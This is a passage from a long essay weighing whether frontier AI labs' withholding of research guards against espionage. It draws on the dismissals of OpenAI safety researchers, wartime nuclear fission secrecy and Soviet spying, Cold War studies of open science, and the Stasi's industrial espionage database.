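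Sharing secrets with evaluators also adds very little to the risk of espionage. In the illustrative lab, where 50 people hold a secret and each has a 0.1 per cent chance of leaking it in a year, adding six evaluators would raise the yearly chance of a leak from 4.9 to 5.4 per cent, assuming they are as trustworthy as the staff and the network is safe. If 2,000 people already know the secret, six more make almost no difference. Fear of spies is therefore a poor reason to keep secrets from a small team of evaluators, though it is a better reason not to publish them.

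### The dismissals at OpenAI

Labs also control what their staff may tell evaluators, and this became a public dispute at OpenAI. On 9 October 2026 the company said it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for a "breach of trust". ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) reported both sides' accounts. OpenAI said an investigation had found that the three "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information" and that the firings had nothing to do with safety concerns or speaking out. The company gave no further details.

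Korbak said OpenAI told him it was firing him over how he communicated with METR, which the company had brought in to investigate the Hugging Face break-in. He replied that talking to METR was his job. Balesni had been working with other companies to keep AI systems possible to monitor, and the researchers' letter said he had taken care to remove sensitive details from what he shared. He believed OpenAI had fired the three for putting safety ahead of its near-term corporate interests.

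Outsiders can't settle this without knowing what the researchers shared and what the rules allowed. If OpenAI's account is right, it enforced an ordinary confidentiality policy, but if the researchers' account is right, it punished the kind of contact that is supposed to make up for unpublished research. The three also feared that how OpenAI communicated about their dismissals had discouraged open disagreement about safety. That could happen under either account, because employees who don't know exactly what the rules permit may tell evaluators less than they're allowed to.

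### Allied governments and defenders

Allied governments use information about AI to write laws, advise companies and prepare for attacks. Bengio and colleagues describe an "evidence dilemma" that governments face because AI systems improve quickly but evidence of their risks appears slowly. Governments that act early may get stuck with ineffective rules, but waiting may leave people exposed to those risks. Withholding research makes the dilemma worse, but publishing every paper wouldn't remove it, because some harms become visible only after many people have used a system.

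In a foreword to the same work, India's technology minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, called for "responsible openness of AI models" and "fair access to compute and data", but did not ask for more research papers. A country with few chips may well need computing power more urgently than papers.

A lab that withholds a paper can still brief an ally. Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body, has tested unreleased American models under agreements with the companies. The wartime patent office made similar exceptions. When it let inventors file abroad, it was usually in the United Kingdom, which had its own secrecy programme. Withholding publication therefore does more harm to allies without such arrangements.

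Defenders outside government have complained more about access to models. Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* quotes an anonymous security researcher who uses frontier models to track how abilities such as persuasion and finding software flaws are developing. He worried that restricting access to the best American systems would leave defenders with fewer ways to see what was coming. Axios adds that researchers can already find many of the same flaws without those models. This is one person's worry, and a paper on training methods would not have given him access to the models.

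Allied institutions probably lose something when labs withhold papers, but the public complaints are mostly about models, data and chips. The evidence that withholding papers hurts allies is therefore weaker than the evidence that it hurts academics and safety researchers.

### Rivals, criminals and weaker states

Competing AI companies also depend on publication, and they may lose more than universities do when it is withheld, because they have the chips and engineers to use a new method at once. Some can learn the method by hiring staff or discovering it independently, but that takes time. Anthropic redacted parts of METR's assessment to deny other developers the help that publication would have given them.

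Withholding publication may also keep a method from some Chinese companies even after Chinese intelligence has stolen it. A spy agency doesn't normally train frontier models, so it would have to pass the method to a company that does. Telling more companies would make the theft more likely to be discovered, which gives the agency a reason to tell only one or two. A published paper would reach every company, including those the agency didn't trust.

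Withholding also works better against smaller states than against China, because smaller states have few spies to spare and will probably use them on their neighbours. Thiergart estimates that most frontier labs were only approaching SL3 in 2025, so a well-funded criminal gang could probably have broken into some of them. Most gangs have little reason to steal a cheaper way of training a huge model, since they could not use it. They would be much more interested in a cheap technique for removing a model's safeguards or making a downloadable model better at hacking, and withholding could keep that from the many criminals who would never try to steal it.

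These cases show that the sceptics' word "mainly" can refer either to the number of people shut out or to the good and harm they would do. Suppose 10,000 people would read a paper, none of them could get the result any other way, and ten would misuse it. By headcount, 99.9 per cent of the people shut out are honest. But withholding the paper would still be worthwhile if the average misuse did more than 999 times as much harm as the average honest reader did good. A paper on training efficiency is unlikely to come anywhere near that ratio, but one that made it easier to build a weapon might exceed it.

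### The commercial reason for silence

Competition gives labs a reason to withhold research even if withholding it does nothing to stop spies. OpenAI cited competition in its GPT-4 report. Anthropic distinguishes commercially sensitive information, such as details of computing and training, from information that could help malicious actors. The first kind would be worth keeping from rivals even without espionage.

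Established companies can also benefit when everyone is secretive. As Gross points out, a firm that can't read its rivals' research loses useful ideas, but its rivals lose them too, so the firm can keep earning money from its past work while newcomers struggle to catch up. He found that the wartime orders hurt large firms less than small ones.

Labs also withhold methods to keep them from competitors, so a lab's silence is weak evidence that it expects to keep its secrets from foreign intelligence. Proof that withholding publication doesn't keep methods from China would not persuade a lab to publish its most profitable ones. Academics lose access to methods a lab would have kept from competitors anyway, whether or not anyone worries about spies. The security argument does additional harm only when it stops a lab from publishing results it would otherwise have released. Those results are likely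 to have less commercial value and probably include a good deal of safety research.

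## What did secrecy about nuclear fission achieve in the 1940s?

In 1940 American physicists stopped publishing their most sensitive research on nuclear fission, mainly to keep it from Nazi Germany. The secrecy continued under the Manhattan Project, the wartime programme that built the first atomic bombs. Its leaders also wanted to keep the work from the Soviet Union, which had several spies inside the project. Germany had no known spy there. Historians have since read records of both countries' nuclear research, so they can compare how the policy worked against a rival that depended on published papers and one that had spies.

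Fission is the splitting of a heavy atomic nucleus. In December 1938, Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann in Berlin found that neutrons could split uranium, and published the result. If each split released enough new neutrons to split further nuclei, a chain reaction would follow, which might power a reactor or a bomb. Physicists everywhere could see this, so only later findings could still be kept secret.

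### Szilard's campaign

Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist who had fled Nazi Germany, had been thinking about chain reactions since 1933. He persuaded the British government to keep his patent on the idea secret, and in 1935 he proposed that physicists in a few countries share dangerous results only with one another (Weart, 1976, *Scientists with a secret*). Leading British physicists thought his chain reaction would not work and found scientific secrecy alien.

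Szilard was in New York when he heard about fission in January 1939, and he asked physicists at Columbia University to keep their work on it quiet. Enrico Fermi, the leading nuclear physicist there, answered "Nuts!" Szilard later recalled that Fermi put the chance of a chain reaction at about 10 per cent, and that their colleague Isidor Rabi said 10 per cent was not remote if they might die of it.

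In March, groups at Columbia and in Paris independently found that uranium releases neutrons when it splits. The Columbia physicists sent their papers to the journal *Physical Review* the day after German troops marched into what remained of Czechoslovakia, then asked the editor to delay printing them. But Frédéric Joliot's team in Paris published its result first. Fermi thought there was now no secret to keep. Szilard replied that nobody had yet published how many neutrons each split releases, which was the crucial number. He also thought Joliot would have to agree to secrecy, because the Americans could read Joliot's results without sharing their own.

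Szilard and his friends then proposed a scheme to the French by telegram. Physicists would send papers to journals as usual, to establish who had made a discovery first, but the journals would hold them until the physicists were sure publication would do no harm. Laboratories in the United States, Britain, France and Denmark would exchange manuscripts in the meantime. Two prominent British physicists supported the scheme, and a competing group in Washington agreed to join.

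Joliot refused to withhold publication. His team believed in open science, expected somebody else to break the agreement, and needed recognition to raise money for work on nuclear power. They doubted that privately circulated papers would stay out of Germany and the Soviet Union. A mistaken press release also led them to think the Washington group had already published the discovery, when that group had reported only a related, harmless effect. One group's refusal was enough to end the scheme, and Columbia told the *Physical Review* to print its papers.

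On 22 April 1939 French physicists published an estimate of three to four neutrons per fission, above the true figure of about 2.5. The estimate convinced many physicists that a chain reaction was a real possibility. Scientists in Britain and Germany wrote to their governments, which began to support research, and Weart thinks the paper may have prompted Soviet physicists to do the same.

Szilard tried again in 1940. By then European countries at war were withholding their fission research, but Americans were still publishing theirs. In February he sent the *Physical Review* a paper arguing that a reactor made of uranium and graphite would probably work, and asked the editor not to print it yet. He also used the paper to press the US government. An intermediary forwarded President Roosevelt a letter in which Albert Einstein warned that the paper would be published unless somebody delayed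 it. The government's uranium committee still left censorship to the physicists. Szilard had suggested to its chairman that young researchers receive extra pay for not publishing, because they had not yet built reputations and would lose the most.

In June 1940 two physicists at Berkeley published their discovery of neptunium. It forms when uranium absorbs neutrons, and it decays into plutonium, which can be used in bombs. The physicists had not seen the connection with fission, but Louis Turner at Princeton had, and Szilard had just persuaded him to hold back a paper predicting that reactors could make a bomb material. Scientists as far away as Britain protested about the Berkeley paper.

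Gregory Breit of the University of Wisconsin was already organizing a better system. He chaired a subcommittee of the National Research Council and asked journal editors to send him every paper on fission. His committee released the harmless ones and circulated the rest to a limited group of researchers. He promised authors that he would eventually publish their work with its original date and an acknowledgement of their public spirit. Within a few weeks the committee controlled all American publication on fission, without government involvement and about 18 months before the United States entered the war. After researchers at Berkeley discovered plutonium that December, they submitted two letters to the *Physical Review*, but the details stayed unpublished until after the war, according to Bernstein, in *Secrets*.

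Breit's system worked where Szilard's first attempt had failed, partly because Breit could go through the journal editors, who saw almost every important American paper. The fall of France also helped him convince people who had disliked secrecy six months earlier.

### Germany and the graphite measurements

The physicists' best-known secret was a measurement of graphite. A reactor that runs on natural uranium needs a moderator, a material that slows neutrons so that they are more likely to split uranium. A good moderator must absorb very few neutrons itself. The main candidates were graphite, a form of carbon, and heavy water, which contains a rare, heavier form of hydrogen and was very hard to obtain.

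In April 1940 Fermi and his student Herbert Anderson measured how readily carbon absorbs neutrons and got a low value, 3.0 millibarns. Fermi lost his temper when Szilard suggested keeping the figure secret. But George Pegram, who oversaw the Columbia group, also asked him to withhold it, and Fermi did.

In January 1941 Walther Bothe and Peter Jensen in Heidelberg put a neutron source inside a sphere of the purest graphite that German industry made in quantity. They measured a diffusion length of about 36 centimetres, but *Piles of piles* (2020) gives the correct value as about 50. The diffusion length reflects how far neutrons travel before the material absorbs them. The calculated absorption varies with the inverse square of this length, so using 36 instead of 50 nearly doubles it.

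Bothe calculated an absorption of 9.2 millibarns for his graphite. To find out how much of this came from impurities, he burned some graphite and tested the ash. The ash accounted for only 1.7 millibarns, so he attributed the other 7.5 to carbon itself. Another German physicist had calculated that a chain reaction could not work if absorption was above 7.8 millibarns, and Bothe concluded that carbon was hardly usable. The German army ruled out carbon in February 1942, and the project concentrated on heavy water, of which it never had enough.

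Weart thought publishing Fermi's figure might conceivably have changed the course of the war. Arvin Quist, in a history of classification quoted in *Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025), also thought the German effort might have gone very differently. On this view, the figure would have shown Bothe that carbon absorbed few neutrons, and he would have looked for impurities in his graphite.

In *Myths of Nuclear Graphite in World War II, with Original Translations*, Park, Herzele and Koeth (2024) reconstructed both countries' experiments and disagreed. They found that both sides had used the same wrong value for how carbon scatters neutrons. After correcting it, they still found that Bothe's graphite was worse than any the Americans considered.

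| Material | Absorption as first reported (millibarns) | Corrected absorption | Corrected impurities, as parts per million of boron |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Siemens graphite, tested by Bothe** | 9.2 | 7.7 | 6.6 |
| **Standard American graphite (AGX)** | 6.7 | 5.5 | 3.4 |
| **Speer graphite, made from purer American coke** | 5.5 | 4.5 | 1.9 |
| **AGOT, purified for the first reactor** | 5.0 | 4.1 | 1.4 |
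| **Pure carbon, modern value** | | 3.2 | 0 |

The main impurity was boron, which absorbs neutrons so strongly that a few parts per million can spoil graphite. Bothe's ash test missed most of it because boron escapes when graphite burns. Fermi did the same test in the same month, and his ash also absorbed less than half of what he expected. Szilard guessed that boron was escaping, but a physicist at the graphite supplier thought the loss would be small. Fermi's original measurement of 3.0 was also partly luck, since American physicists got 4.9 when they repeated it in 1942.

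The Germans found the boron without American help. Wilhelm Hanle in Göttingen reported it in April 1941. The army acknowledged his finding in a review ten months later but judged purer carbon practically impossible to make. Bothe apparently never learned of Hanle's result directly. The army distributed reports only to people it thought needed them, so German secrecy may have kept Bothe from learning why his measurement was wrong.

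The Americans made cleaner graphite by using an unusually pure petroleum coke from Pennsylvania and hotter furnaces. Germany had stopped receiving American petroleum coke in January 1940, three months before Fermi had a result to withhold, and was desperately short of coke for making steel. Fermi's figure could have given German physicists a reason to look for cleaner graphite nine months before Bothe's test, but it would not have given them the raw material.

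A working reactor would also have left Germany a long way from a bomb. *The Peculiarities of the German Uranium Project (1939–1945)* (Popp and de Klerk, 2023) found that the project did no work on a bomb or on plutonium. David Holloway, the leading historian of the Soviet bomb, said in the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *David Holloway's Interview* (2018) that the armaments minister, Albert Speer, asked the physicist Werner Heisenberg in 1942 how much money he needed. Heisenberg named such a small sum that Speer decided the scientists weren't serious.

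Withholding a different result may have mattered more. In 1940 Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls, refugee physicists in Britain, calculated that a bomb needed only kilograms of highly enriched uranium, not tons. Their memorandum led to a secret British study, the MAUD report, which convinced the British and American governments that a bomb was feasible. Holloway says the Germans never did the equivalent work. Secret British recordings of Heisenberg in captivity after the war show that he was still unclear about how much material a bomb needed. Historians disagree about whether he had tried to find out.

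Peierls had already published the method behind this calculation, after wondering whether he should. Two Soviet physicists, Yakov Zeldovich and Yulii Khariton, used his paper in 1941 to calculate that a bomb would need about 10 kilograms. German physicists could have used the same paper. Secrecy did keep important results from Germany, but there is only weak evidence that any one of them would have changed the outcome, because Germany made so little use of what it already had.

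### How a Soviet physicist noticed the silence

In early 1942 Georgy Flerov, one of the Soviet Union's best fission researchers, looked through foreign journals for articles on fission. He found that scientists in Britain, the United States and Germany had published nothing on the subject for two years, according to the Linda Hall Library. He concluded that they must be working on a bomb, and in April he wrote to Stalin to urge a Soviet programme.

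Because Breit's censorship spread to every important paper on fission, the gap in the journals was easy to notice. A reader like Flerov knew who had been working on fission and roughly what they should have published next. He couldn't learn how to build a bomb from the missing papers, but their absence suggested that other governments thought they could build one.

He could also have misread part of the silence. JF Ptak Science Books, a bookseller's blog, repeats a Soviet physicist's claim that the lack of any American response to Flerov and Petrzhak's discovery helped convince the Soviets that an American bomb was under way. The blog adds that Stalin's 1939 pact with Hitler gave Americans another good reason not to reply.

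Nobody knows how much Flerov's letter influenced Stalin. A 1995 review of Holloway's *Stalin and the Bomb* in the New York Review of Books said it was unclear whether the letter would have made a difference on its own, because Soviet intelligence had also obtained the MAUD report and information about German research. Soviet scientists had also proposed a bomb earlier. In February 1941 the physicist V.A. Maslov urged the defence commissar to organize military work on atomic energy, basing his case on recent papers, most of them published abroad (*Letter from V.A. Maslov to the People's Commissar of Defence of USSR*). Stalin ordered a small research project in September 1942.

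### What the spies delivered

The MAUD report reached Moscow in October 1941, almost certainly from John Cairncross, a British official who spied for the Soviet Union. It described a bomb using about 25 pounds of enriched uranium. Soviet officials did nothing with it for about a year. The German army was advancing on Moscow, and Lavrentiy Beria, who ran the secret police, suspected the information was a trap. When Igor Kurchatov, the physicist chosen to lead the Soviet project, read it in late 1942, he concluded that a bomb was much more feasible than Soviet scientists had thought.

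The most valuable spy was Klaus Fuchs, a German-born physicist and communist who had fled to Britain. He joined the Manhattan Project's weapons laboratory at Los Alamos in 1944. Fuchs reported that plutonium splits spontaneously so often that a simple bomb would not work. Soviet scientists had no plutonium, so they could not have measured this themselves. In June 1945 he gave the Soviets a detailed description of the solution, an implosion bomb, which uses conventional explosives to squeeze a ball of plutonium. According to the Carnegie Corporation of New York (1995), he included a sketch showing the bomb's components and important dimensions.

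Less than 0.1 per cent of the Manhattan Project's employees were Soviet spies, but together they passed on about 10,000 pages of technical material. The Independent's review of Holloway's book said Soviet intelligence had "a running commentary on the Manhattan Project". Theodore Hall, the project's youngest physicist, volunteered to spy in 1944, when he was 19, and gave the Soviets information about separating uranium isotopes, among other things. Alan Nunn May supplied a tiny sample of uranium-235 and data on a Canadian reactor, and David Greenglass passed on part of the design of a plutonium bomb's triggering mechanism.

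Keeping the research out of journals did nothing to stop spying by people whose jobs gave them access to it. The project's internal secrecy didn't stop Fuchs either, because he was one of the theorists who needed to understand how the bomb worked.

Hall's case also suggests that the absence of publicly known thefts at AI labs is weak evidence that none have happened. American investigators identified him from decrypted Soviet messages, but they could not prosecute him without revealing that they could read those messages. The public learned what he had done only when the government released the messages in 1995, half a century later.

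### How much time the spies saved

The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb on 29 August 1949, and the design was essentially a copy of the American plutonium bomb. In *Stalin and the Bomb*, Holloway estimated that espionage saved the Soviets two or three years, since they could have built a bomb without it by 1951 or 1952. This is an informed judgement that can't be tested. The Carnegie Corporation of New York reported his view more loosely, as a saving of "months or even years".

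Michael Gordin, another historian of the Soviet bomb, is less sure that the spies saved any time. Soviet scientists feared that Fuchs's description was disinformation, so they checked and recalculated everything. But Gordin accepts that the stolen material removed a good deal of uncertainty. It helped that two spies supplied the implosion design, and the added certainty mattered to scientists who thought they might be shot if the first test failed. Checking a design is also usually easier than inventing one, so Holloway's estimate seems more likely than that the spies saved no time.

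Stolen information could also mislead. Fuchs had reported on early American ideas for a hydrogen bomb. Holloway (1996) wrote in *New Light on Early Soviet Bomb Secrets* that these reports triggered Soviet interest in such a bomb but did not contain a workable design. Soviet scientists kept trying to make the early American approach work until early 1954, three years after the Americans had found a better one. The first Soviet hydrogen bomb, tested in 1953, used a different design of their own. Fuchs had also passed on an idea that later proved central to the better American design, but neither side understood its importance in the late 1940s.

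At first, a shortage of uranium held the Soviet bomb project back more than a lack of information did. In August 1945 the Soviet leadership did not know where it would get enough uranium. That year Khariton had found about 100 tons of uranium oxide hidden in a German town, and he later said, citing Kurchatov, that this had saved a year in building the first experimental reactor. Most of the uranium for the early bombs came from eastern Europe, especially from deposits in the Soviet zone of Germany whose size became clear only in 1946.

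The Soviet Union also had to build an industry. In early 1945, after more than three years of intelligence, the project probably employed at most about 1,000 people. Stalin made it the state's highest priority only on 20 August 1945, two weeks after the bombing of Hiroshima had shown everyone that the weapon worked. By 1951 more than 600,000 people were working on it, about half of them looking for uranium or mining it. Kurchatov had first promised a bomb for 1947, but problems with plutonium production delayed him, and the project had no highly enriched uranium until 1951.

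The stolen implosion design was still valuable because of these shortages. A simpler bomb would have needed highly enriched uranium, which the Soviets could not yet make. Implosion let them use plutonium instead, so by failing to protect the design, the United States also weakened its own attempt to control the world's uranium.

### The Smyth Report

The US government published an official account of the Manhattan Project, written by the physicist Henry Smyth, less than a week after Hiroshima. It explained the physics, the scale of the effort, and in general terms how the project had produced its bomb materials, but it left out the design of the bomb.

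General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, approved publication of the report for several reasons. The scientists thought that citizens of a democracy needed to know the basic facts, and Groves expected the Soviets to learn most of them anyway. He also wanted a clear limit on what former employees could say, because tens of thousands of them were about to go home and face questions from reporters. They could then discuss what the report contained but had to keep quiet about the rest.

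Groves thought the technical details were the real secrets. His critics at the time replied that knowing which broad approaches had worked would save another country much effort. Gordin thinks the critics were more right than wrong. The Soviets quickly translated the report and used it as a guide to ways of separating uranium, a checklist of problems to solve, and a textbook for thousands of engineers new to the subject.

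The spies' reports could not have served this last purpose, because Kurchatov had to hide their source and showed most of what they contained to almost nobody. His colleagues credited him with remarkable scientific intuition. An engineer at a uranium plant could read Smyth's report but not Fuchs's. The writer Aleksandr Solzhenitsyn recalled finding a copy of Smyth's report in a prison camp and later lecturing on it to his cellmates in Moscow.

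The Soviet Union benefited from the Smyth Report, a published overview, even though it had some of the best-placed spies in history. This is good evidence against the premise that a state able to steal a result gains little from reading about it. However, nobody has reliably estimated how much time the report saved, and its effect is hard to separate from that of the spying because Soviet scientists used stolen documents to fill in what Smyth had left out.

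Groves's team also tried to withdraw a sentence it had already released. The first edition of the report, of about 1,000 copies, mentioned that an unforeseen "poisoning" effect, in which fission products absorb neutrons, had nearly stopped the plutonium reactors from working. The editors removed this sentence from the edition that Princeton University Press published in September 1945. The Russian translators worked mainly from the Princeton edition, but their version includes the sentence. The American physicist Arnold Kramish noticed this in 1948 and concluded that someone in the Soviet Union had studied the report in great detail. Anyone who compared the two American editions would have seen which sentence the censors considered sensitive.

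### How far the comparison with AI goes

Mark and Scher compare AI chips to fissile material and algorithmic advances to nuclear science. They point out that the science behind the bomb was mostly public before the war, but building it required infrastructure that only governments could supply. AI differs because private companies already have the chips and data centres. The Soviet Union needed four years to build an industry that could use the information Fuchs had sent, but a Chinese company that already trains large models could start testing a stolen training method immediately.

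Most of the Manhattan Project's spies acted out of political conviction and risked decades in prison or execution. AI company employees face smaller penalties, as Linwei Ding's sentence of less than a year suggests, and competitors can offer them a lot of money. Governments also had little commercial reason to publish or sell bomb designs, but AI labs have to release products, and customers can learn from using them.

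After the war, the Atomic Energy Act let the US government classify nuclear research, even by private scientists, but Mark and Scher think a similar rule for AI would probably be challenged on free-speech grounds under the First Amendment. They think it would survive only if the government could show a direct, immediate and irreparable threat. For now, AI labs withhold research voluntarily, as physicists did in 1940, but they have no committee like Breit's to decide which papers are harmless and circulate the others to trusted researchers.

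Alex Wellerstein, whose *Restricted Data* is a history of American nuclear secrecy, doubts that other sciences should copy that secrecy. *Is Nuclear Secrecy Worth the Costs?*, a National Interest article about his book, says that secrecy has had limited value in stopping the spread of nuclear weapons and has stifled public debate. Wellerstein allows that secrecy might suit information that others are unlikely to discover independently, that could do far more harm than good, and that its holders can effectively control. Wartime fission research met the second condition, but physicists in several countries were making the same discoveries, and the Manhattan Project could not stop Fuchs and Hall from passing secrets to the Soviets. Wellerstein also warns that governments rarely lift controls on information quickly.

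## What did Cold War evidence show about open science and stolen technology?

The Manhattan Project had unusually well-placed spies, so it may be a poor guide to how secrets usually leak. From 1970 onwards, American scientists and officials studied how long technical secrets last, how much the Soviet Union learned from open research, and whether restricting that research would help. Files from the KGB and from the Stasi, East Germany's secret police, have since revealed more about how the recipients used what the spies collected.

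### The 1970 task force on secrecy

In July 1970 a task force of the Defense Science Board (1970), which advises the US Department of Defense, reported on how well military secrecy worked. Its members did not oppose weapons research. The physicist Frederick Seitz chaired it, and Edward Teller, who had helped invent the hydrogen bomb, was a member.

They thought that classified technical information was unlikely to stay secret for five years, and that officials should assume others would learn it in as little as one. This was an informed guess that covered independent discovery as well as spying, so it doesn't show how much sooner a spy gets a secret than an honest competitor would. One of their examples was the hydrogen bomb, which the United States and the Soviet Union both guarded closely, yet Britain and China built their own without much delay.

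The task force made an early version of the argument that sceptics now make about AI labs. Its members wrote that classification may sometimes keep information from America's friends more effectively than from its potential enemies, because a determined and unscrupulous opponent would usually get the information eventually, while "restrained friends" and incompetents would not. Some members thought complete openness would benefit the country in the long run, but the group agreed that Americans would not accept it.

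They recommended protecting fewer secrets more strictly. They thought the Pentagon could cut the volume of classified technical information by perhaps 90 per cent, mostly by opening up research and early development, and then enforce the rules properly on the rest. They thought detailed drawings and special manufacturing techniques most deserved protection, especially when a new weapon was close to deployment. They were wary of compartments for research, because a short access list keeps out people who might have useful ideas. They examined one such programme and thought the Pentagon should never have imposed the restriction.

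Advocates of openness pointed out that America's lead in microwave electronics and computing grew after the government released its wartime research in 1946. This suggests that openness helped, but both fields might have boomed after the war anyway. Gross's study of wartime patents is a better test of whether secrecy holds back later inventions.

One year of secrecy must have seemed short to people planning weapons that took many years to build, but it would be a long time in AI, where DeepSeek took 130 days to match and publish o1's method. A lab that accepted the task force's estimate could therefore cite it as a reason to withhold a result.

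### The Corson report

In 1982 the Department of Defense and the National Science Foundation sponsored a study of whether the government should restrict scientific communication to keep technology from the Soviet Union. Dale Corson, a former president of Cornell University, chaired the panel. Intelligence agencies gave its members secret briefings, and six members with higher clearances saw more sensitive material.

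The panel's report, *Scientific Communication and National Security* (National Academy of Sciences, 1982), found that the Soviet Union had acquired a great deal of militarily useful American technology, but that open scientific communication seemed to account for only "a very small part" of it. The report gave no percentage. The closest figure comes from *Statement of Admiral B.R. Inman* (1982), in which the CIA's deputy director told the Senate that Soviet and East European intelligence services had made about 70 per cent of the Soviet Union's acquisitions of militarily useful Western technology.

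Inman's figure includes everything the intelligence services collected, even what they collected openly, so it overstates the share that spies stole. Most of the remainder came from legal purchases, open publications and other Soviet organisations such as the trade ministry. Only a small percentage came from scientists and students on exchange visits.

The six members with higher clearances reported separately in *Memorandum from the Intelligence Subpanel* (Deutch, Killian and colleagues, 1982) that every militarily important loss the agencies had specifically traced had occurred outside universities and open communication. But the agencies had concentrated on other channels, and a committee to study the whole problem had existed only since late 1981. Damage from a published idea is also much harder to trace than damage from a smuggled machine, because an analyst would have to follow the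 idea from an American laboratory into a Soviet design bureau and then into a particular weapon. The lack of known cases is therefore only moderate evidence that open science did little harm.

The panel recommended leaving university research unrestricted unless it met all four of the conditions below, from the National Academy of Sciences' summary. These conditions were written for universities, but they are also useful for testing the claim that an AI lab must keep a training method secret for national security.

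| Condition for restricting research | How an AI training method compares |
|---|---|
| **The technology is developing rapidly, and science quickly becomes application** | Fits well |
| **It has direct military uses, or has both civilian and military uses and involves production techniques** | Often fits, since a training recipe is a production technique |
| **Its transfer would give the Soviet Union a significant military benefit soon** | Hard to show for most individual methods, with China in the Soviet Union's place |
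| **The United States is the only source, or friendly countries that also have it protect it equally well** | Fails once a Chinese lab has found the method independently |

If research met all four conditions but didn't justify classification, the panel would have given the government 60 days to request changes to a paper, but the university would have kept the right to publish.

In September 1985, President Reagan adopted much of this approach in directive NSDD-189, *National Policy on the Transfer of Scientific, Technical and Engineering Information*. He told agencies to leave federally funded fundamental research unrestricted "to the maximum extent possible". An agency that needed to control such research was to classify it, and to decide whether to do so before awarding the money. According to Physics Today, the government had previously used export rules and an amendment to the Atomic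 Energy Act to keep dozens of unclassified papers out of conferences that foreigners attended, and scientific societies had protested. *Continuing debate over science and secrecy*, an article in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, argued that the directive and its cover memorandum left the administration a loophole.

NSDD-189 offers little direct guidance to frontier labs. It defines fundamental research as work whose results scientists ordinarily publish and share. That definition excludes proprietary research and product development, and therefore a company's unpublished training method.

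### What the Soviet Union collected

In the same month, the Office of the Secretary of Defense released a much more alarming account, *Soviet Acquisition of Militarily Significant Western Technology* (1985). It describes a programme run by the Military Industrial Commission, or VPK, which oversaw Soviet weapons development. Weapons designers told the VPK what they wanted, and the VPK turned their requests into lists of items to acquire, often with a budget for each. Intelligence services and other Soviet organisations then tried to obtain them.

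The Soviet Union acquired roughly 100,000 Western documents a year through this programme, about 90 per cent of them unclassified. The intelligence services probably supplied about 10,000 classified documents a year. NASA's documents and contractor studies were the most important source of unclassified aerospace material, and they saved Soviet engineers years of work on a space shuttle. Soviet collectors also targeted at least 35 scientific conferences.

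The National Academies' *Balancing the National Interest* (1987) says that the Pentagon's account drew on the Farewell papers, KGB documents that a Soviet officer had passed to French intelligence. No agency put its name to the account, but Gates, who was in charge of analysis at the CIA, told a correspondent in *Letter to (Sanitized) from Robert M. Gates* that he might find "the graphics and style familiar". This suggests that the CIA had prepared the account.

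These figures are useful because they came from the Soviets. The Corson panel had struggled to find out what happened to Western technology after it reached Moscow, whereas the Farewell papers included the recipients' own assessments. But the American government chose which figures to release while it was trying to persuade the public and its allies to tighten controls, and Soviet managers tended to exaggerate how much money the acquisitions had saved them. The Pentagon still thought the estimates were conservative, partly because they probably left out capital costs.

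### How both findings can be true

The Corson panel and the Pentagon were measuring different things. A count of documents gives a conference paper and a radar design equal weight, though their value can differ enormously. Soviet evaluators judged only 5 to 10 per cent of the requests filled in the late 1970s to be the most significant for military research. Intelligence services were involved in about 90 per cent of those. Scientific and academic organisations, which collected openly, met about 20 per cent of all the filled requests but accounted for only about 5 per cent of the most significant acquisitions.

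The savings Soviet officials reported show a similar difference. Information that the KGB and the GRU (Soviet military intelligence) gathered at a group of especially useful conferences saved roughly 100 person-years of research. Documents on the radar of the American F-18 fighter probably saved more than 1,000 person-years and about five years of development time.

Collecting so much material also had drawbacks. Deutch and colleagues thought perhaps 100,000 people were sifting unclassified foreign material for the Soviet Union, and doubted this was an effective way to get technology into weapons. According to the Office of the Secretary of Defense, Soviet projects used only about 20 per cent of the more than 400,000 documents that the VPK programme collected from 1976 to 1980.

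Open material could still do harm. Intelligence officers obtained 90 per cent of the most significant acquisitions, but they did not steal all of these, since they also went to conferences and collected unclassified papers. Government restrictions are a better guide to how much of the material was open. Western governments probably restricted about three quarters of the most significant acquisitions in some way, leaving about a quarter unrestricted. That quarter includes ordinary commercial equipment as well as documents, but it is too large to ignore.

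Open publications also helped Soviet spies. Inman told the Senate that Soviet collectors did "a very thorough vacuum cleaning" of public material to aim their espionage better. A spy can learn from a paper which laboratory has solved a problem and which of its engineers to approach. Withholding the paper removes that help, but a sudden halt in publication can also attract attention, as it did Flerov's in 1942.

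Another problem with applying the Corson panel's finding to AI labs is that governments and companies were already keeping much of their most sensitive work out of journals, which may be why open science leaked little of military value. The finding is good evidence that ordinary university research did little damage, but much weaker evidence about what would have happened if Hughes Aircraft had published its radar designs. A frontier lab's best training methods are more like those designs than like ordinary university research.

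### What the Stasi's informants were worth

The best measurement of what a capable intelligence service can gain from industrial secrets comes from East Germany. The Stasi's foreign branch kept an electronic database, SIRA, of what its informants sent home, and by luck it survived the collapse of the regime in 1989. The economists Glitz and Meyersson used it in *Industrial Espionage and Productivity* (2020) to estimate how much the spying had helped East German industry.

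*Industrial Espionage and Productivity* (Glitz and Meyersson, 2017), an earlier version, describes the data. The scientific and technical part of SIRA lists 189,725 pieces of information from 2,968 informants between 1968 and 1989. Each entry gives the date, the source and keywords such as "microelectronics" or "IBM". Glitz and Meyersson took the 2,000 most common keywords, matched as many as they could to 16 industrial sectors, and counted how much information each sector received every year. Computers and electronics received by far the most.

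They then compared these counts with total factor productivity, which measures how much a sector produces from a given amount of labour and capital. For each sector, they calculated the gap between West and East German productivity and tested whether it narrowed, or widened less, after the Stasi received more information about that sector. They allowed for the size of the original gap and for each country's own research, measured by patent applications.

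This correlation could be misleading if the Stasi had sent its spies into industries that were about to improve anyway. Glitz and Meyersson therefore ran the analysis using only information from informants who were already active at the start of the period. They also used the sudden loss of particular informants, which cut off information to some sectors more than others. Both methods gave somewhat larger effects than the main one. They also found that the Stasi's information had no effect on the productivity gap between West Germany and other developed countries, as one would expect if it helped only East Germany.

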